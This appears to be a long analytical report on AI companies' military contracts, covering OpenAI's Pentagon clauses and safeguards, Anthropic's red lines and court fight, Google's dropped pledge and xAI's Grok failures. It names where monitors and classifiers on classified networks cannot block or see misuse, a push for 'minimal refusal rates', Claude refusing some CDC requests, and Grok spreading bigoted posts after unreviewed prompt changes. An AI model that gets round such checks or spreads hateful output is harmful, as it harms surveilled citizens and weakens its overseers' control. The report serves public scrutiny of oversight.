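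Carson then imagined how an "evil" general counsel at the Pentagon would get round the wording. In the foreign intelligence law that the clause cites, "surveillance" means using a device to acquire the contents of communications, so the general counsel could argue that searching data the government has already bought is only analysis. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to get round, but both suggest continuing activity, and a single search for everyone who was near a certain street in Tulsa on 2 March would arguably be neither. Carson also noticed that the Department only "understands" the limitation to prohibit these things, whereas a contract would more naturally provide that it does prohibit them.

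Carson's first argument is weaker than his second. The clause expressly covers tracking, surveillance or monitoring done with purchased data. If analyzing purchased data could never count as any of the three, those words would have no effect, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect. This objection doesn't apply to his second argument, about single searches. Carson also isn't neutral, because he co-founded a political action committee that Anthropic partly funds. He did say that the language looked like an improvement if both sides carry it out in good faith.

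Other critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Jeremy Howard, an AI entrepreneur, shared an informal reading by the head of his law firm, which thezvi also quoted. The lawyer wrote that courts set a high bar for intention and that the clause does not cover recklessness or negligence. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording was a "get out of jail free card".

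The new wording matters most for what intelligence agencies call incidental collection. An agency that gathers data to watch foreigners also gathers data on many Americans, and the government has long maintained that this is legal because the Americans are not the target. Tech Policy Press lists the wording's effect on such datasets among the issues the deal leaves unresolved.

If an analyst asks the model to use a broker's data to list everywhere a named American's phone went in March, the new wording clearly forbids it. If the analyst asks which phones were near a certain mosque on one afternoon, the answer is disputable because of Carson's argument about single searches. If the analyst asks for a foreign official's contacts, and half the people in the dataset are American, the Department would probably regard the request as permitted, though it could expose far more Americans than the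 first request.

OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. This would be a clear limit, but neither of the new sentences contains it. OpenAI wrote only that the Department had "affirmed" it. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that a real restriction would be in the contract. He thought only publishing the contract could settle the matter. Mulligan had promised to explain the terms more fully, but on 3 March she wrote that she did not feel obliged to share contract language. Bullock was more understanding, since defence contractors don't usually publish their contracts and Anthropic hadn't published its own.

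### Four safeguards on a network few people can see

Enforcing contract terms requires some way to detect a breach. OpenAI names four safeguards: it keeps the models in the cloud, controls the safety stack, has cleared staff involved and can terminate the contract. The table lists the evidence an auditor would want for each, and who could probably see it. The last column is inferred from how classified work is usually organised. To see a record, a person needs both a security clearance and a job-related reason.

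| Safeguard | Evidence that it operates | Who could probably see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | A list of every machine that holds the model, checked against the machines themselves; records of which other systems receive the model's output | Cleared staff at OpenAI and the cloud provider; Pentagon security officials |
| Safety stack | Test prompts that break each red line, sent through the live classifiers; logs of blocked requests and of changes to the classifiers | Cleared OpenAI engineers; government testers on the same network |
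| Cleared staff | Their number and postings; written authority to halt a use; a record of concerns they raised and what followed | Cleared managers at OpenAI; the military unit they work with |
| Right to terminate | The clause itself; a route by which news of a breach reaches someone who can act on it; any past notices of breach | Lawyers for both parties; government overseers who ask |

None of the four safeguards appears in the contract text that OpenAI published, which only restricts how the Pentagon may use the system. OpenAI describes them in its own words around that text. The September papers supply part of what is missing. They include an amendment dated 27 February, obtained by The Intercept, with a clause on OpenAI engineers working inside the military and a section headed "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. That section may well fully explain OpenAI's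 control of its safety stack, but for now the heading shows only that the parties wrote something about oversight.

Cloud deployment is probably the easiest of the four to verify, because someone with access can look for copies of the model. But it protects less than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device, which its contract does not allow. This restriction rules out a drone with OpenAI's model on board, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send the list to drones running simpler software. An auditor would therefore also have to check where the model's output goes. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference, since military users would run such models in the cloud anyway.

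The safety stack matters more, and outsiders know the least about it. OpenAI has said that it runs and updates classifiers, but not how many there are, what they look for or how often they are wrong. Some forbidden uses are also hard to recognise from text. "Summarise where this person went in March" might be lawful intelligence work if the person is a foreign officer and a breach of the contract if she is a teacher in Ohio. A classifier cannot distinguish these cases unless the prompt comes with information about who the person is, which an intelligence office may not want to include. A good audit would therefore include pairs of test requests with the same wording but different targets.

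It is also unclear whether the stack may refuse a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI writes that it has "full discretion" over the stack, but the contract permits all lawful purposes. thezvi reports that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought so hard over similar wording because both believed it would bar Anthropic from building in refusals of lawful requests. OpenAI apparently believes that the Pentagon will respect the stack's refusals. According to CNBC, as cited by The Intercept, Altman told staff at a meeting on 3 March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would hold ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract. OpenAI's discretion and Hegseth's authority would conflict if the Pentagon insisted on a use that a classifier had blocked.

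The papers released in September suggest that the Pentagon has cared about refusals. Biddle found a version of the contract in which the Department asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI responded that this was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon denied having agreed to it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that they agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed version was the signed one. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation because the Department needed more time to look into the matter.

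OpenAI's account could well be true, since agencies do sometimes release the wrong documents. If so, the customer asked for fewer refusals and OpenAI said no, which would be the best evidence in this case of a safeguard affecting a decision. If the account is false, OpenAI agreed in February to weaken the safeguard it advertised three weeks later. The signed text, which both parties have, would settle the question.

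The February amendment gives OpenAI's cleared engineers the job of helping government employees install and use the system. They may work in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". An engineer there might well notice misuse, but would be there to help the unit use the model, not to inspect the unit. OpenAI says that safety and alignment researchers will also be "in the loop" without explaining what they would see or could stop. The Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, so a small team could review only a sample of what they do, and only if it received the logs. Staff who found a breach could not describe it to colleagues without clearances, who may include most of the people who decide whether to end the contract.

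OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the contract, which it could in principle enforce by switching off access, because the models run in the cloud. But it would have to prove a breach of terms that depend on how "lawful", "appropriate" and "intentionally" are interpreted, against a customer that has its own lawyers and controls much of the evidence. It would also know that Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused his terms. A record of breach notices would show whether OpenAI uses its right to terminate at all. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether there have been no breaches or whether breaches have gone unreported.

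OpenAI has become more cautious about how much it claims to be able to see. In February it promised to verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. Its principles, published in July, refer to "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited". *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI's August announcement, goes further and states that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". This does not flatly contradict the February promise, since a company can check how an army uses its product without supervising the army, but it does shift most of the checking to the government.

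### Inspectors, Congress and the Pentagon's tests

The Pentagon's inspector general could examine all this, since the office audits the department's programmes and has staff with security clearances. Unlike OpenAI's engineers, an inspector could trace a model's answer to the operation that used it and ask whether a person had really made the decision. The secretary of defense can block an inspection that touches operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must then be told. The congressional committees that oversee the armed forces and intelligence can also demand classified briefings. These consist mostly of answers from the people under scrutiny, which auditors rank as the weakest form of evidence, so a committee would learn more by sending its own investigators to sample the logs.

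Both kinds of overseer could compare the signed contract with the published extracts, which would take an afternoon and settle several of the disputes above. They could tell the public whether the extracts are fair without revealing anything about operations.

The Pentagon directive that the contract cites requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to go through rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment, to ensure that it performs as intended in realistic conditions. Such tests are valuable because they should catch failures such as a targeting system that mistakes buses for tanks. They do not check whether the intended use is acceptable, so a surveillance system that performed exactly as its owners intended would pass. The security tests on the unclassified ChatGPT would not normally check this either, since such tests are about whether data could leak or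 attackers could get in. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considers the Biden administration's rules on military AI risk already inadequate and expects that the Trump administration may weaken them further.

OpenAI's August programme is meant to make the overseers better at this work. The company promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. It also plans to pilot tools that let authorised reviewers examine a model's inputs, outputs and use of other software around a government decision, which are the right records to examine. The reviewing institutions would control the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials would see them. This protects reviewers from pressure by OpenAI, but the public would still be unable to check the result. OpenAI announced these plans for the coming year almost six months after the classified agreement.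 Its February and March announcements gave no start date for classified use, but by September The Intercept described OpenAI's tools as already deployed across classified networks.

### What changed after the rush

Altman said OpenAI should not have rushed the deal out on Friday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes him as admitting that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and calling it a good learning experience for higher-stakes decisions. He addressed the timing and the impression it made, but didn't say who had approved the deal that week or whether anyone had advised waiting.

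Kalinowski's complaint was that OpenAI announced the agreement before properly defining its guardrails. She resigned five days after the company published improved wording, which could not change the order of events. The amendment is fair evidence for her side, because OpenAI would not have needed to add a ban on surveillance with purchased data on Monday if it had properly defined the guardrails on Friday. OpenAI says it had been working on technical safeguards for classified use before that week, and she may have known about only part of that work. Still, the chief executive and Kalinowski, a departing senior employee, agreed that the announcement came too soon, despite being on opposite sides of the dispute.

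The change to the contract text is well documented, although OpenAI had reportedly not yet signed it on 3 March. In September, a spokesman told The Intercept that the red lines are "reflected in our signed agreement". His list included a ban on directing autonomous weapons but omitted the condition about human control. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the July announcement, calls the same unconditional wording a contractual restriction. Either the signed contract is stricter than the published clause, or OpenAI is describing a narrow clause in broad terms.

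A change to internal approval would instead settle questions such as who has to read the next contract before the chief executive announces it. The nearest thing on record is one sentence in the July principles, in which OpenAI promises "a set process" for deciding how the principles apply to each national security or law enforcement deal. OpenAI compares this process to the common law, in which documented decisions build up into precedent. This is sensible, because a written decision from July would make it awkward to decide the opposite in a hurry the following February.

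But OpenAI does not say who runs the process, at what stage of a deal it begins or whether it can stop one. It plans to share the precedents "with the company", consistent with legal and security obligations, but does not promise to share them with outsiders. It also does not mention any review of the February contract by the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's account of the new approval procedure is a statement of intent, and the first evidence of the procedure in practice would be a deal that was delayed, changed or turned down because of it.

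OpenAI took more care over writing the principles than over the February deal. It brought in David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, to help run the work and give his independent judgment, and it held listening sessions with staff. That is good practice for drafting a policy, but OpenAI doesn't have to repeat it before the next contract. The later appointments don't create a required check on new contracts either. Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* describes Driscoll as an adviser who will help governments and allies find practical uses for AI. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, leads OpenAI's national security strategy. Neither account mentions a power to approve or block deals.

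The principles also changed the promise about weapons. The February red line was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." In July, OpenAI ruled out systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people. It added that appropriate judgment does not require a human decision on every action, and that targeting is not forbidden in itself but needs closer review. For example, a commander might authorise a group of drones to attack any armoured vehicle within a ten-kilometre square for two hours, leaving the drones to choose the vehicles. The February red line would bar OpenAI's technology from directing these drones, but under the July principles the company could approve that use.

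OpenAI calls the two documents consistent and applies the principles to its existing Pentagon work. They are consistent in that the principles don't cancel a stricter term in a contract, but for a future contract, the principles alone would allow more. The principles are stricter on surveillance in one respect, because they cover "analysis" as well as collection and monitoring. That would address Carson's point that searching purchased data is only analysis. But the principles don't mention purchased data, and their ban applies to "unauthorized or unconstrained" activity, which again leaves open what counts as a constraint.

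OpenAI has also offered to support legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. Unlike a contract term, a statute could bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chooses and give courts or inspectors a definition to apply. OpenAI did not specify a bill or wording in the principles or the July announcement.

The March update also said that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and the Department's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI said it would take part and expected the group to be an important forum on privacy and national security. OpenAI does not mention the group in the July principles, the July announcement or the August programme, although all three deal with the questions the group was supposed to discuss. A list of members or the minutes of one meeting would show that the group exists.

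## Military terms at Anthropic, Google and xAI

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic on the same Friday that it signed its classified agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic had restricted military use of its models from the start, and it lost the Pentagon as a customer when it refused to lift the last two restrictions. Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work ten months before its Gemini models arrived on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. xAI won a Pentagon contract while its safety framework was still a draft. Outsiders know most about Anthropic because its dispute went to court and both sides had to put evidence on the record.

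### What Anthropic allowed and what it could see

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers. These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

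Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which thezvi describes as using autonomous weapons with no human in the kill chain. The surveillance prohibition protects only Americans, and the warfare prohibition would probably not stop Claude from recommending targets to an officer who then decides whether to fire. The contract is secret, so outsiders do not know how it defines mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare.

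Anthropic therefore had its rule in place before the military got access. Lin's order gives unusual detail about whether the rule could be enforced, and calls the restrictions on military use "a purely contractual limit". The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and it cannot change a deployed model or switch it off.

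If an analyst in November 2025 had given Claude Gov a broker's file of phone locations and asked for a profile of everyone who attended a series of protests, the request would probably have broken the usage policy. Claude might have refused because of its training, and the monitor might have recorded a high score, but Anthropic would not have found out unless somebody had told it.

thezvi, who relies partly on private sources, describes much stronger controls, with classifiers that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. The court evidence deserves more weight. Anthropic did have a motive to play down its control over Claude Gov, since the government was accusing it of having too much. But the government runs these systems and had every reason to correct a false statement about them, and it left this one unchallenged.

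In an internal memo that The Information published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater". He may have been right, but his criticism is weaker because Anthropic's own monitor on Claude Gov could not stop a forbidden use or report one to the company.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

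From December to March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei gave different reasons for the two red lines. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, and Anthropic might then drop that red line without contradicting itself. But better models would make the worry about surveillance law more pressing.

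According to thezvi, part of the disagreement was over the phrase "as appropriate". Michael wanted a clause in which the Pentagon promised human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered this a loophole, because the Pentagon could decide that an override was not appropriate. thezvi also reports that in the last days of the talks the Pentagon offered to drop most uses of the phrase, but insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. He relies partly on unnamed sources and acknowledges that they could be wrong or lying. If they are right, the talks failed over a form of surveillance that the Pentagon considers legal and would therefore count among "all lawful uses", but that a ban on mass surveillance would prohibit.

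On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and told him that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, by invoking the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

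Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. This would have prevented military contractors from paying for Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

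Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that define the term differently, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. Section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it.

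In California, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most claims on 27 August. She found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under Section 3252, that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott it, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished it for its speech. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court, the government backed away from his claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

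The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 law and refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a military conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product in the plain sense of the word, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports.

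On free speech, the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. Lin had relied on Hegseth's attacks on the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and on the timing of his announcement, a day after Amodei's public statement. But Hegseth's deadline for accepting the term expired on the afternoon of the announcement, so the timing fits both explanations and is weaker evidence of retaliation than the attacks are.

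The courts also differed over how far Anthropic could impose its restrictions on the military. Lin accepted that Anthropic could not enforce the usage policy by technical means. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as calling the company "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". These statements are mostly compatible, because Anthropic can't make a model refuse anything new once the Pentagon has it but could train the next model to refuse more. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before they approve it. These tests should reveal obvious refusals but could miss one that occurs only in rare circumstances, possibly including an emergency.

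There is little evidence that this had ever caused trouble. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) names two incidents that the majority relied on, and Lin had examined both. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

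The other was a remark an Anthropic executive made to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The majority understood Anthropic to have said that the operation would violate its terms. Lin found that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, and neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. Michael's own memo described the use as "clearly permitted" under the terms of service.

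The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could apply to any large developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The defence secretary would choose which developers to exclude. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson described the choice a contractor would now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

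On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

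For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader designation and the agency actions connected with it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Contractors have to remove Claude from work on those contracts only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

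### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. Voters elect a president, who commands the armed forces within laws that Congress passes and courts interpret, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a supplier that can forbid uses the law allows is setting military policy, and voters cannot remove it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as writing that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

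*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a practical version of the argument, that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but an officer would not want to wait for the company to answer while missiles were in the air. Agreeing on the exceptions in advance would have avoided this problem.

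In his statement of 26 February, Amodei conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he claimed that Anthropic may decide what it sells and that it understands how its models fail. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was no more dictating policy than a manufacturer that refuses to certify its helicopters for flight in a hurricane, since the army can buy a different helicopter.

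The comparison works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability, on which a manufacturer has expertise. Its objection to mass surveillance was also about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. AI companies have no special authority on that question, although they can refuse to take part, like anyone else.

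The Pentagon's argument also depends on the law settling which uses are acceptable and on someone checking that the law is followed. The Pentagon writes many of the relevant rules itself, and its lawyers have approved the warrantless purchase of Americans' location data. Elected officials can only oversee surveillance they know about. This doesn't entitle Anthropic to the contract, but it means that deferring to elected government is in practice deferring to the Pentagon's lawyers, at least until Congress or a court reviews what they approved.

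The Pentagon was entitled to insist on its terms, and Anthropic was entitled to refuse them. The Pentagon could then have let the contract end and hired another company. Democratic control of the armed forces does not explain why a contractor such as a caterer should have to give up Claude. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is easier to defend, because a contractor could build Claude into a system that the military relies on.

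### What the refusal cost

Anthropic showed outsiders that a commitment had changed a decision, which companies rarely do. Hegseth had stated the penalties two days before Amodei refused, so the company knew it was risking more than a $200 million contract. It later told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's maximum value. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

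The refusal is much better evidence that Anthropic meant its red lines than any published policy could be. It proves that the company would not give up these restrictions in the negotiation, but not that the military had kept to them, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. It also proves nothing about the restrictions that Anthropic gave up in the same talks.

The refusal may have hurt Anthropic less than it feared. The government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen since the dispute, which Lin attributed to her injunction. On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for public relations. If refusing the Pentagon helped Anthropic's business, the episode is weaker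 evidence of how the company would act when keeping a principle only hurts it. Still, Amodei could not have known in February that a judge would block most of the penalties within a month.

The refusal also did not stop the military from using AI as it wished. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and Hegseth had other suppliers. A red line held by one company mainly changes who gets the contract. It could have more effect if several suppliers held it, but the supply chain risk designation makes this less likely. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and companies that watched the case may prefer to write a red line with exceptions, or no red line at all.

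Nine months later, the parties still describe the commitment differently. On CNBC on 20 November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. RedState, which is not sympathetic to Anthropic, lists weapons development among the uses the company had permitted. Publishing the usage policy would resolve the disagreement.

### Google's pledge and what replaced it

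Google once had a stricter public rule than Anthropic. In April 2018, a letter signed by more than 3,000 Google employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, which misdates the letter to 2019, quotes its demand for a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". In June 2018, Google announced principles that ruled out weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was less than the staff had asked for, since Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

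On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of things it would not build. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In place of the list, they promised human oversight, respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and an assessment of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Google also described the general reviews its models and products go through before launch, but it did not name a body that would judge military deals or promise to publish the decisions.

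The change made the rule far harder to check. If Google had built a missile guidance system in 2024, anyone who found out could have shown that it broke the pledge. Today somebody at Google could decide that the system's benefits outweigh its risks, and the project would comply with the new rule. An outsider would need to see the assessment to argue otherwise. International law sets some limit, but it permits most weapons.

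In July 2025, Google received a Pentagon award with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. On 9 December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as the first model. Google described unclassified office uses, such as summarising policy handbooks and drafting checklists. The old pledge would probably have allowed all of this, so Google did not need to drop it to join the platform. But the pledge would have given staff and the public a text to cite when the Pentagon asked for more. A month after the launch, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts, which leaves little room for Google to set restrictions case by case.

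Staff pressure produced a rule at Google in 2018, and Google employees have continued to object since. In March 2026, a group of them joined OpenAI employees in filing a brief for Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They signed in their personal capacities and defended Anthropic's right to keep its own rule.

### xAI's framework and Grok's failures

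xAI had the least in place when the Pentagon hired it. The companies at Seoul had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. xAI met the date with a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and it promised a finished version within three months. It published the final framework on 20 August, more than three months late. The Pentagon had announced its award to xAI, again worth up to $200 million, on 14 July. The framework deals with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so even a punctual version would not have set limits on military surveillance or weapons.

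By July, xAI also had a record of failed controls. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It promised to publish its prompts, require review of every change and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

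On 8 July, six days before the Pentagon announced its award, Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and explained that a code update had exposed Grok to outdated instructions for 16 hours. It removed the code and published a new prompt. The controls xAI announced in May were meant for very similar problems. A review should have caught instructions that told Grok not to fear offending people, and monitoring staff should have noticed the posts well within 16 hours. Either xAI had not fully implemented these controls by July or they did not work.

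On 22 December 2025, the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's models to GenAI.mil. Around the new year, people were using Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but still let subscribers make them. On 12 January, Hegseth said that Grok would go live inside the department later that month. X did not announce measures to stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing until 14 January.

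These failures are relevant to the Pentagon because they show how xAI manages changes to its model. They happened in a consumer product, and the military version may have other instructions and no image editing. But if an unreviewed update can alter Grok's answers on X, the Pentagon should want to know what prevents the same thing from happening on a military network.

The review that the Pentagon made public concerned data security. In December, the Pentagon announced that xAI's models would be available at Impact Level 5, which Lin's order describes as one of the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Such a certification addresses whether outsiders can get at the data, so Grok could pass it and still give a logistics officer a false or bigoted answer. The Pentagon may also have tested Grok's behaviour, as it does with each new Claude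 model, but it has not published any results.

xAI has since gone further. By early March 2026 it had signed a contract for classified networks, though its model was not yet ready for them, according to thezvi, whose account rests partly on unnamed sources.

| Company | Rule | Date of rule | Date of military access | Evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage policy that bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | In force throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude | 2024; Claude Gov from March 2025; designated a supply chain risk in March 2026 | Two court cases, with sworn statements and government records; the contract and usage logs are secret |
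| Google | Ban on weapons and surveillance work, later replaced by case-by-case assessment | June 2018; replaced on 4 February 2025 | Award in July 2025; Gemini on GenAI.mil from 9 December 2025 | Published principles and announcements; no published assessments of military deals |
| xAI | Safety framework, with no specific limits on military use | Draft in February 2025; final version on 20 August 2025 | Award on 14 July 2025; GenAI.mil agreement announced on 22 December 2025; classified contract by early March 2026, according to thezvi | The framework and xAI's own explanations of Grok's failures; no published Pentagon test of Grok's behaviour |

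## Safety frameworks when models reach their thresholds

The red lines in the Pentagon contracts limit what a customer may do with a model. A safety framework bases its rules on what the model can do, and it can require a company to hold back a model before any customer uses it. Such a rule restricts a company little while its models are too weak to trigger it. Anthropic rewrote its rule in February 2026, before the rule had required it to pause. OpenAI reached its highest threshold that summer without having written the safeguards that were supposed to apply at that level.

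### From a test to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could cause such harm in an unprecedented way. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

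In cybersecurity, a High model might automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

A model passes through four steps:

1. **Test.** Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that almost never refuses, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
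2. **Threshold.** The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. **Safeguard.** Staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and set a measure and a pass mark for every safeguard. This goes into a Safeguards Report.
4. **Decision.** The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse the decision.

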